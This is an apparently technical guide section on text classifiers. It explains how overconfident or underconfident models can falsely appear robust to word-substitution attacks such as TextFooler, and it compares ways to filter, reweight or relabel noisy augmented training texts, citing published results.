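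An attack program cannot try every possible edit, so it uses changes in confidence as a guide. TextFooler, for example, starts with the words that affect the model's output most. Suppose a review has a margin of 3.5, which gives a confidence of 97.1%. If removing "good" lowers the margin to 2.5 (92.4% confidence) and removing "film" lowers it to 3.4 (96.8%), the program starts with "good".

At a temperature of 0.01, the three margins become 350, 250 and 340. A computer using ordinary precision rounds all three confidence scores to exactly 100%, so the scores can't be used to rank the words by importance. Raina and colleagues found that word rankings from the ordinary and overconfident versions had average correlations of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't alter the true order of the words, so rounding and ties probably explain the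 low correlations.

Extreme underconfidence can cause the same problem. With an average confidence of 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 59.2% with extreme underconfidence and to 84.8% with extreme overconfidence.

Average confidence can also understate the effect of the edits. The ordinary model's average confidence was 97% on the original reviews and 86% on those edited by PWWS, but it classified only 20% of the edited reviews correctly. Most of that 86% must therefore be confidence in the wrong class. A large gap between confidence and accuracy is expected because PWWS looks for edits that cause mistakes, but the gap shows that a good ECE on ordinary texts is weak evidence of good calibration on edited ones.

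Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted an adversarial training method from image research, and the resulting model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, about three times that of the ordinary model, but fell to 18.4% after calibration. They traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales each training gradient to the same length. The gradient normally shrinks as confidence approaches 100%, so the rescaling probably keeps pushing the logits apart. Adding only this step to ordinary training raised the measured accuracy to 47.2%, but calibration reduced it to 18.8%.

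### Real gains from a higher training temperature

Training at a high temperature can produce some real robustness. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 while training the model, which led it to produce logits that were further apart. They then removed the training temperature and ran the attacks with and without calibration. Both models in the next table used gradient rescaling, which helped preserve accuracy at high temperatures.

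| Test on Rotten Tomatoes | Trained at 1, calibrated | Trained at 200, not calibrated | Trained at 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

Calibration reduced the apparent gain in accuracy under TextFooler from 38 points to 8. The smaller gain is also uncertain, since the standard deviation across three training runs was 4.6 points.

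The best temperature varies between datasets. On tweets sorted by emotion, training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.5% to 11.8% but lowered accuracy on the original tweets by 7 points. On the full AG News training set, a temperature of 20 reduced accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only about a tenth of the training data, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

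The suggestion that wider gaps between logits make predictions harder to flip is incomplete, because multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 also widens the gaps without changing any prediction. To make the model more robust, training must reduce the share of the gap that an edit removes.

Later studies of training temperature have not always separated real gains in robustness from apparent ones. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared several defenses on sentiment and other text tasks. Training at a temperature of 10, and a variant that adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty, gave the best accuracy under attack. In describing their setup, Wang and Lin do not mention calibrating the models before the attacks, so these gains may be partly illusory.

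Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, found a similar warning sign in image classifiers. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 94% under one attack, but only from 19% to 37% under another. They attribute the larger gain to a weakness in the attack and say the model remains vulnerable to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

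### Calibrating before the comparison

When an attack program uses confidence to find its edits, a fair comparison of two models requires a few extra steps:

1. Calibrate each model by temperature scaling on held-out original texts with checked labels.
2. Run the same attack on both calibrated models, with the same limits on edits and attempts.
3. Give the edited texts to the original, unscaled models and compare their accuracy. Any edit that flips the calibrated version also flips the original.

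This requires the logits, because the margin is lost once the computer rounds a confidence score to 100%. Platt scaling is a poor substitute because it can change predictions, and it gave very unstable results in Raina and colleagues' tests.

Ordinary temperature scaling may not fully expose an extremely underconfident model's vulnerability to attack. On Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under TextFooler was still 21.9% after scaling. Raina and colleagues therefore searched for the temperature at which an attack on validation texts reduced accuracy the most, which lowered the figure to 17.8%. This search is slower because it repeats the attack at each temperature.

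Testing a model on edits that fooled another model is quicker than attacking it directly, but it can overstate the model's robustness. Raina and colleagues gave the overconfident adversarially trained model the edits that TextFooler had found for the ordinary model, and its accuracy was still 52.5%. When they calibrated the model and attacked it directly, its accuracy was 18.4%.

Calibration made almost no difference for models without extreme confidence. The ordinary model's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8% with or without it. Calibration is also unnecessary when measuring the flip rate in a paired test with a fixed set of edits, because the choice of edits does not depend on the model's confidence.

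## Removing, reweighting or relabelling suspect augmented texts

An augmentation program can produce more suspect copies than anyone has time to check, so the engineer needs a rule for handling them. Researchers disagree on the rule. Some methods remove copies with a high loss because their labels are probably wrong. Others favor these copies because the model can learn the most from them. A third group keeps the texts but replaces their labels.

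### Wrong labels and hard texts

The gradient of a text's loss is proportional to 1 minus the model's confidence in the given label. For a copy with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01, so training on it changes the model very little. For "The film is hardly good", labeled negative with 30% confidence, the factor is 0.7, and the label is right, so the model can learn a new way to express a complaint. For "The film is good", labeled negative with 2.9% confidence, the factor is 0.97, but the label is wrong, so training on it moves the model toward the wrong prediction.

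Whether to favor or remove high-loss copies therefore depends on how many of them have wrong labels. Light paraphrases of news stories rarely change the topic, so a high loss on one probably means unfamiliar wording. Randomly deleting words from a short review is more likely to reverse its meaning.

A small human check can settle whether to remove the copies with the highest loss or give them extra weight. People could label 50 of these copies, chosen at random, without seeing the recorded labels. If 40 of the recorded labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels among all the high-loss copies is probably between 66% and 90%, so extra weight would mostly train the model on wrong labels. If only 5 are wrong, the share is probably between 3% and 22%, and removal would mostly discard correctly labelled texts.

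### Giving more weight to high-loss copies

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, train a model to do well under the least favorable weighting of the copies, with a penalty for very uneven weights. For a text *i* with loss ℓ<sub>i</sub>, this leads to the weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

The sum covers a parent text and its copies. A smaller λ makes the weights more uneven. At λ = 1, the value used in their experiments, the weight is inversely proportional to the confidence in the given label. The next table applies the formula to invented scores.

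| Text | Recorded label | Confidence in the label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is not good (parent) | Negative | 70% | 4% |
| The movie is not good | Negative | 60% | 4% |
| The film is good | Negative (wrong) | 2.9% | 92% |

With copied labels, the damaged copy would dominate training. Yi and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a program that changes "She is my daughter" to "He is my daughter" when the task is to judge whether sentences are acceptable. For texts, they therefore replace the copied labels with the output probabilities of a BERT model they had already trained on the task.

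The method was tested on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard language benchmark, and BERT filled in 40% of the words in each copy.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 83.5 |
| Augmentation, equal weights | 84.1 |
| Augmentation, more weight on high-loss copies, BERT's labels | 84.5 |
| Augmentation, more weight on high-loss copies, copied labels | 78.1 |

Changing the source of the labels made a difference of 6.4 points, compared with 0.4 for changing the weights. With copied labels, the method did worse than no augmentation.

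### Selecting high-loss copies

*When Chosen Wisely, More Data Is What You Need* (Kamalloo, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi, 2022) introduced Glitter, which selects the one or two augmented copies with the highest loss from a pool of usually eight per text and trains on those. It repeats the selection as the model changes.

In one of their main setups, they first trained a model on the task, then used its output probabilities as the targets for a new model of the same kind. The loss on a copy then measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and it doesn't use the copied label. Glitter would therefore select "The film is good" only if the new model had not yet learned to score it as the first model does.

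The next table shows results on film-review sentences (SST-2), paraphrases (MRPC), questions paired with possible answers (QNLI) and entailment (RTE). The MRPC figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies.

| Copies used for training | SST-2 | MRPC | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
| Only those with at least 90% confidence | 95.0 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 83.8 |
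| Only those the model assigns to the parent's class | 94.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
| One or two at random | 94.3 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 84.5 |
| One or two with the highest loss | 95.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 85.9 |

High-loss copies were more useful than random ones, and filtering by confidence brought no real gain. But the first model had already replaced the labels copied from the parent texts, so the filters had few obvious label errors to remove. Filtering may still help when the copied labels are kept.

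In *EPiDA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) try to balance diversity and quality. They give each copy a diversity score, which is high if the model's loss on the copy is high with the parent's label, and a quality score, which is high if the model's prediction for the copy stays close to its prediction for the parent. They scale both scores to between 0 and 1, add them, and keep the copies with the highest totals.

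Their own example shows a weakness in this approach. The parent text is a tweet whose author is "really excited" about a new novel, *Go Set a Watchman*.

| Edit | Diversity | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a Watchman" → "a security guard" | 0.86 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| "excited" → "mad" | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| "comes" deleted | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The copy with "mad" ranks above the one with the harmless deletion because its high loss makes up for its poor quality score. If the program kept two of these three copies, it would train on an angry tweet labelled as excited.

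### Soft labels from a teacher

In *On-the-fly Denoising for Data Augmentation in Natural Language Understanding*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) keep every augmented text but ignore the label copied from its original. They assume that the original dataset has fewer errors than the augmented texts, so a model trained only on the originals can correct the augmented texts' labels.

1. Train a classifier, called the teacher, on the original texts.
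2. Give each copy a soft label *q*, which is a probability for every class instead of a single answer. It comes from the teacher's logits, rescaled by a temperature τ.

3. Train a second classifier of the same kind, called the student, on the originals with their recorded labels and on the copies with their soft labels. If *p* is the student's probability, the loss on a copy is:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

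4. Run every text through the student twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Penalise the student if its two sets of probabilities, *p*<sup>(1)</sup> and *p*<sup>(2)</sup>, differ from their average *p̄*:

$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln\frac{\bar{p}_k}{p^{(i)}_k}$$

The student minimizes the sum of three averages, with a number α that sets the importance of consistency:

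$$L = L_{\text{originals}} + L_{\text{soft}} + \alpha L_{\text{drop}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "The film is good" the same logits as in the running example. The soft label is then 97.1% positive at τ = 1 and 85.2% positive at τ = 2, so the student trains on a less confident target at τ = 2.

If the student gives the sentence an 80% probability of being positive, training on the copied label "negative" produces a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and lowers that probability. Training on the soft label at τ = 1 produces a loss of 0.26 and raises the probability towards 97.1%.

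Suppose this 80% is the average of two dropout runs that gave 90% and 70%. The consistency loss is then about 0.035. Fang and colleagues set α to 10 in their text classification tests, so the weighted loss is 0.35. If both runs had given 80%, the loss would be zero.

### How the treatments compare

Fang and colleagues tested BERT on small samples from five datasets: question types, irony in tweets, news topics, sentiment in tweets and offensive tweets. They made the copies with EDA, setting the probability of each kind of edit to 0.05. The comparison included consistency training, which teaches a model to make the same prediction for a copy as for its parent.

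The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, as a percentage. One percent of the tweet sentiment data is about 200 tweets. The last two columns are averages over all five datasets.

| Method | Tweet sentiment, 1% of data | Tweet sentiment, 10% of data | Five datasets, smaller samples | Five datasets, larger samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 54.1 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
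| EDA | 56.6 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| EPiDA | 57.2 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Highest-loss copies kept (Glitter) | 57.7 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| Lowest-loss copies kept | 57.1 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| More weight on high-loss copies | 56.8 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| Consistency training | 57.1 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 75.3 |
| Soft labels only | 57.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| Soft labels and dropout consistency | 57.2 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 76.0 |

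On the smaller sample of sentiment tweets, plain EDA gained 2.5 points, and the best treatment added only another 1.2. The new method tied with EPiDA and scored below Glitter, but the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. With ten times as many tweets, all nine results were within 0.4 points of each other, so neither augmentation nor any of the treatments made much difference.

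The new method did best on the other four datasets. Averaged over all five, it beat EDA by 2.5 points with the smaller samples and by 1.0 with the larger ones. It also took less computation than filtering, since it needed only three copies, while EPiDA and the two loss filters chose three from 50 candidates. However, Fang and colleagues tuned its temperature for each dataset, which may have given it a small advantage.

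Comparing the two loss filters tests the opposing views directly. With the smaller samples, keeping the highest-loss copies beat keeping the lowest-loss ones on four of the five datasets. This would make sense if such light edits left most labels correct, because a high loss would then usually mean a hard text. With the larger samples, the two filters had almost the same average results.

EPiDA's results here are less impressive than in the original study. On 10% of the same sentiment data, Zhao and colleagues reported an F1 of 63.9 with EPiDA and 56.0 with EDA. In Fang and colleagues' tests, EDA alone reached 65.8, so much of the earlier gain may have come from a weak baseline.

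Fang and colleagues also tested reversed labels on copies in the irony dataset. When they reversed half of the copies' labels, EDA's F1 fell from 64.6 to 60.4, below the 63.1 that BERT reached without augmentation. The new method stayed at 65.5, but only because it does not use the copies' labels. F1 fell from 64.4 to 61.6 when only the lowest-loss copies were kept, although this selection should have removed many of the reversed labels. The description of the test does not make clear whether the labels were reversed before or after the selection. If they were reversed afterwards, the selection could not have removed them.

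### Errors that the student learns from its teacher

Soft labels help only if the teacher is right more often than the copied labels. For example, an edit might change "The film is not good" to "The movie is not good", which is still negative. A teacher that ignores "not" might label the copy 97.1% positive, replacing a correct label with a wrong one. The dropout term would not help, because the consistency loss is zero when the student predicts 97.1% positive in both runs.

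In Cegin and colleagues' human checks, 95–97% of labels were still correct after word insertion and replacement. Relabelling such texts with a teacher model that is right on only 90% of them would add errors, although soft labels do less harm than hard ones when the teacher's confidence is low.

Fang and colleagues' teacher also trained on the originals of the copies it labels, so it may repeat labels it has memorised. An engineer could avoid this with the grouped folds used for ranking, but with only 100 or 200 originals, the smaller training sets might make the teachers too weak.

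Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, give an example of inherited errors. They had GPT-4 label real texts from 14 social science tasks, such as finding speeches about immigration, and trained BERT on 1,000 of its labels per task. The table shows the models' median precision and recall, measured against human labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
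| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on people's labels | 0.71 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 assigned too many texts to the class, and the BERT models trained on its labels did the same. A newer language model might label more accurately, but a model trained on its labels would still tend to copy any remaining systematic errors.

### Relabelling compared with removal

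Cao, Jiang and Fan, in *SLaNT*, combine a suspect label with new predictions instead of discarding it. SLaNT is a method for sentiment analysis of user comments, with four steps:

1. Train three language models, stopping early to limit memorisation, and flag suspect labels by confident learning.
2. Make three altered versions of each flagged text.
3. Average the three models' predictions over the three versions, and combine this average *q̄* with the recorded label *ỹ*:

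$$\bar{y} = w\tilde{y} + (1-w)\bar{q}$$

4. Train a model on the unflagged and relabeled texts, using MixUp to blend pairs of examples.

The weight *w* is the confidence in the recorded label. For "The film is good", labeled negative, *w* is 0.029. If the average prediction is 95% positive, the new label is 0.971 × 95%, or about 92% positive. SLaNT then sharpens the label by moving it closer to certainty. For example, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise 92% to about 99%.

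Cao and colleagues compared SLaNT with confident learning, which removes the flagged texts, and with MW-Net, which learns to give suspect texts less weight. The table shows accuracy on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, with random label noise.

| Noise setting | Removal | Less weight | SLaNT, one relabelling model | SLaNT, three relabelling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 61.7% |
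| 40% | 55.4% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| 60% | 48.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| 80% | 31.3% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 38.2% |

With 20% noise, relabelling by one model was no better than removal, so the small gain from relabelling depended on having three models. With more noise, removal discarded a large part of the dataset, and relabelling was clearly better. The share of wrong labels was somewhat lower than the noise setting, because a randomly chosen replacement could match the original label.

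Random label errors are an easy case for relabelling. But if all three models have learned the same mistake from an augmentation program, their average prediction will match the wrong label.

### Removing inconsistent labels from GPT-4

Pangakis and Wolken also tested whether removing doubtful labels improves the training data. They had GPT-4 label each text three times, with some randomness in its answers, and called a label consistent if all three answers matched. About 85% of the labels were consistent, and these were considerably more accurate than the others.

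They then trained BERT on 1,250 texts per task, with and without the roughly 250 texts whose labels were inconsistent. Removing those texts lowered F1 by an average of 0.004. F1 rose in five tasks, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. The largest change was in hate speech detection, where it fell from 0.276 to 0.210.

Pangakis and Wolken conclude that the classifiers are fairly robust to noise in the labels. But removing the suspect texts also made the training set about a fifth smaller, and the harm from having fewer texts may have roughly cancelled out the benefit of cleaner labels. They did not remove 250 texts at random for comparison, so their result can't separate the two effects. Shevchenko and Bruches made a similar comparison in their tests on sentence acceptability and found that removing suspect texts did less harm than removing random ones.

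Inconsistent answers are also common on texts that are hard to classify, and GPT-4 can give the same wrong answer every time. The filter could therefore remove useful hard examples and keep GPT-4's systematic errors.

### Choosing and testing a treatment

1. Set aside original texts with checked labels for the final test, and others for choosing thresholds and temperatures. Keep all copies of these texts out of the training set.
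2. Score the augmented texts using grouped folds. Have people label a sample of the high-loss copies for each type of edit, and a random sample of the rest.
3. Choose a treatment based on what the sample shows:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Most labels are right | Keep the copies, and perhaps try giving the high-loss ones more weight |
| One type of edit causes most errors | Change or drop that edit and make new copies |
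| A parent's label is wrong | Correct it and check the labels of all its copies |
| Many labels are wrong, but the right class is clear | Relabel by hand, or with a teacher that was more accurate than the copied labels on the sample |
| Many texts are garbled or ambiguous | Remove them |

4. Train several models on the treated data and several on the untreated data, changing only the random starting point within each group.
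5. If the treatment removes texts, train control models after removing the same number of copies at random from each class. For reweighting, shuffle the weights among the copies of each parent instead.
6. Compare all the models on the test set of originals.
7. Repeat the paired test on the retrained models, using both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it.

Suppose accuracy is 90.0% with all the augmented copies and 90.5% after filtering. If removing the same number of copies at random also gives 90.5%, the gain probably did not come from finding wrong labels. The random removal has to match the filter's count in each class, because a filter that removes mostly rare-class texts also changes the balance between classes.

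Confirming a small gain also requires a large test set. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 60 of 1,000 test reviews, and the new model is right on 35 of these and the old one on 25. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but if the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

The paired test can reveal damage that does not show up in accuracy. If a classifier handles negation badly, correctly labeled texts containing "not" will often have a high loss, and a filter may remove many of them. The retrained model might do slightly better on ordinary reviews but still predict "positive" when "The film is good" becomes "The film is not good". Consistency training, like SAFER, could also make a model less responsive to such edits.
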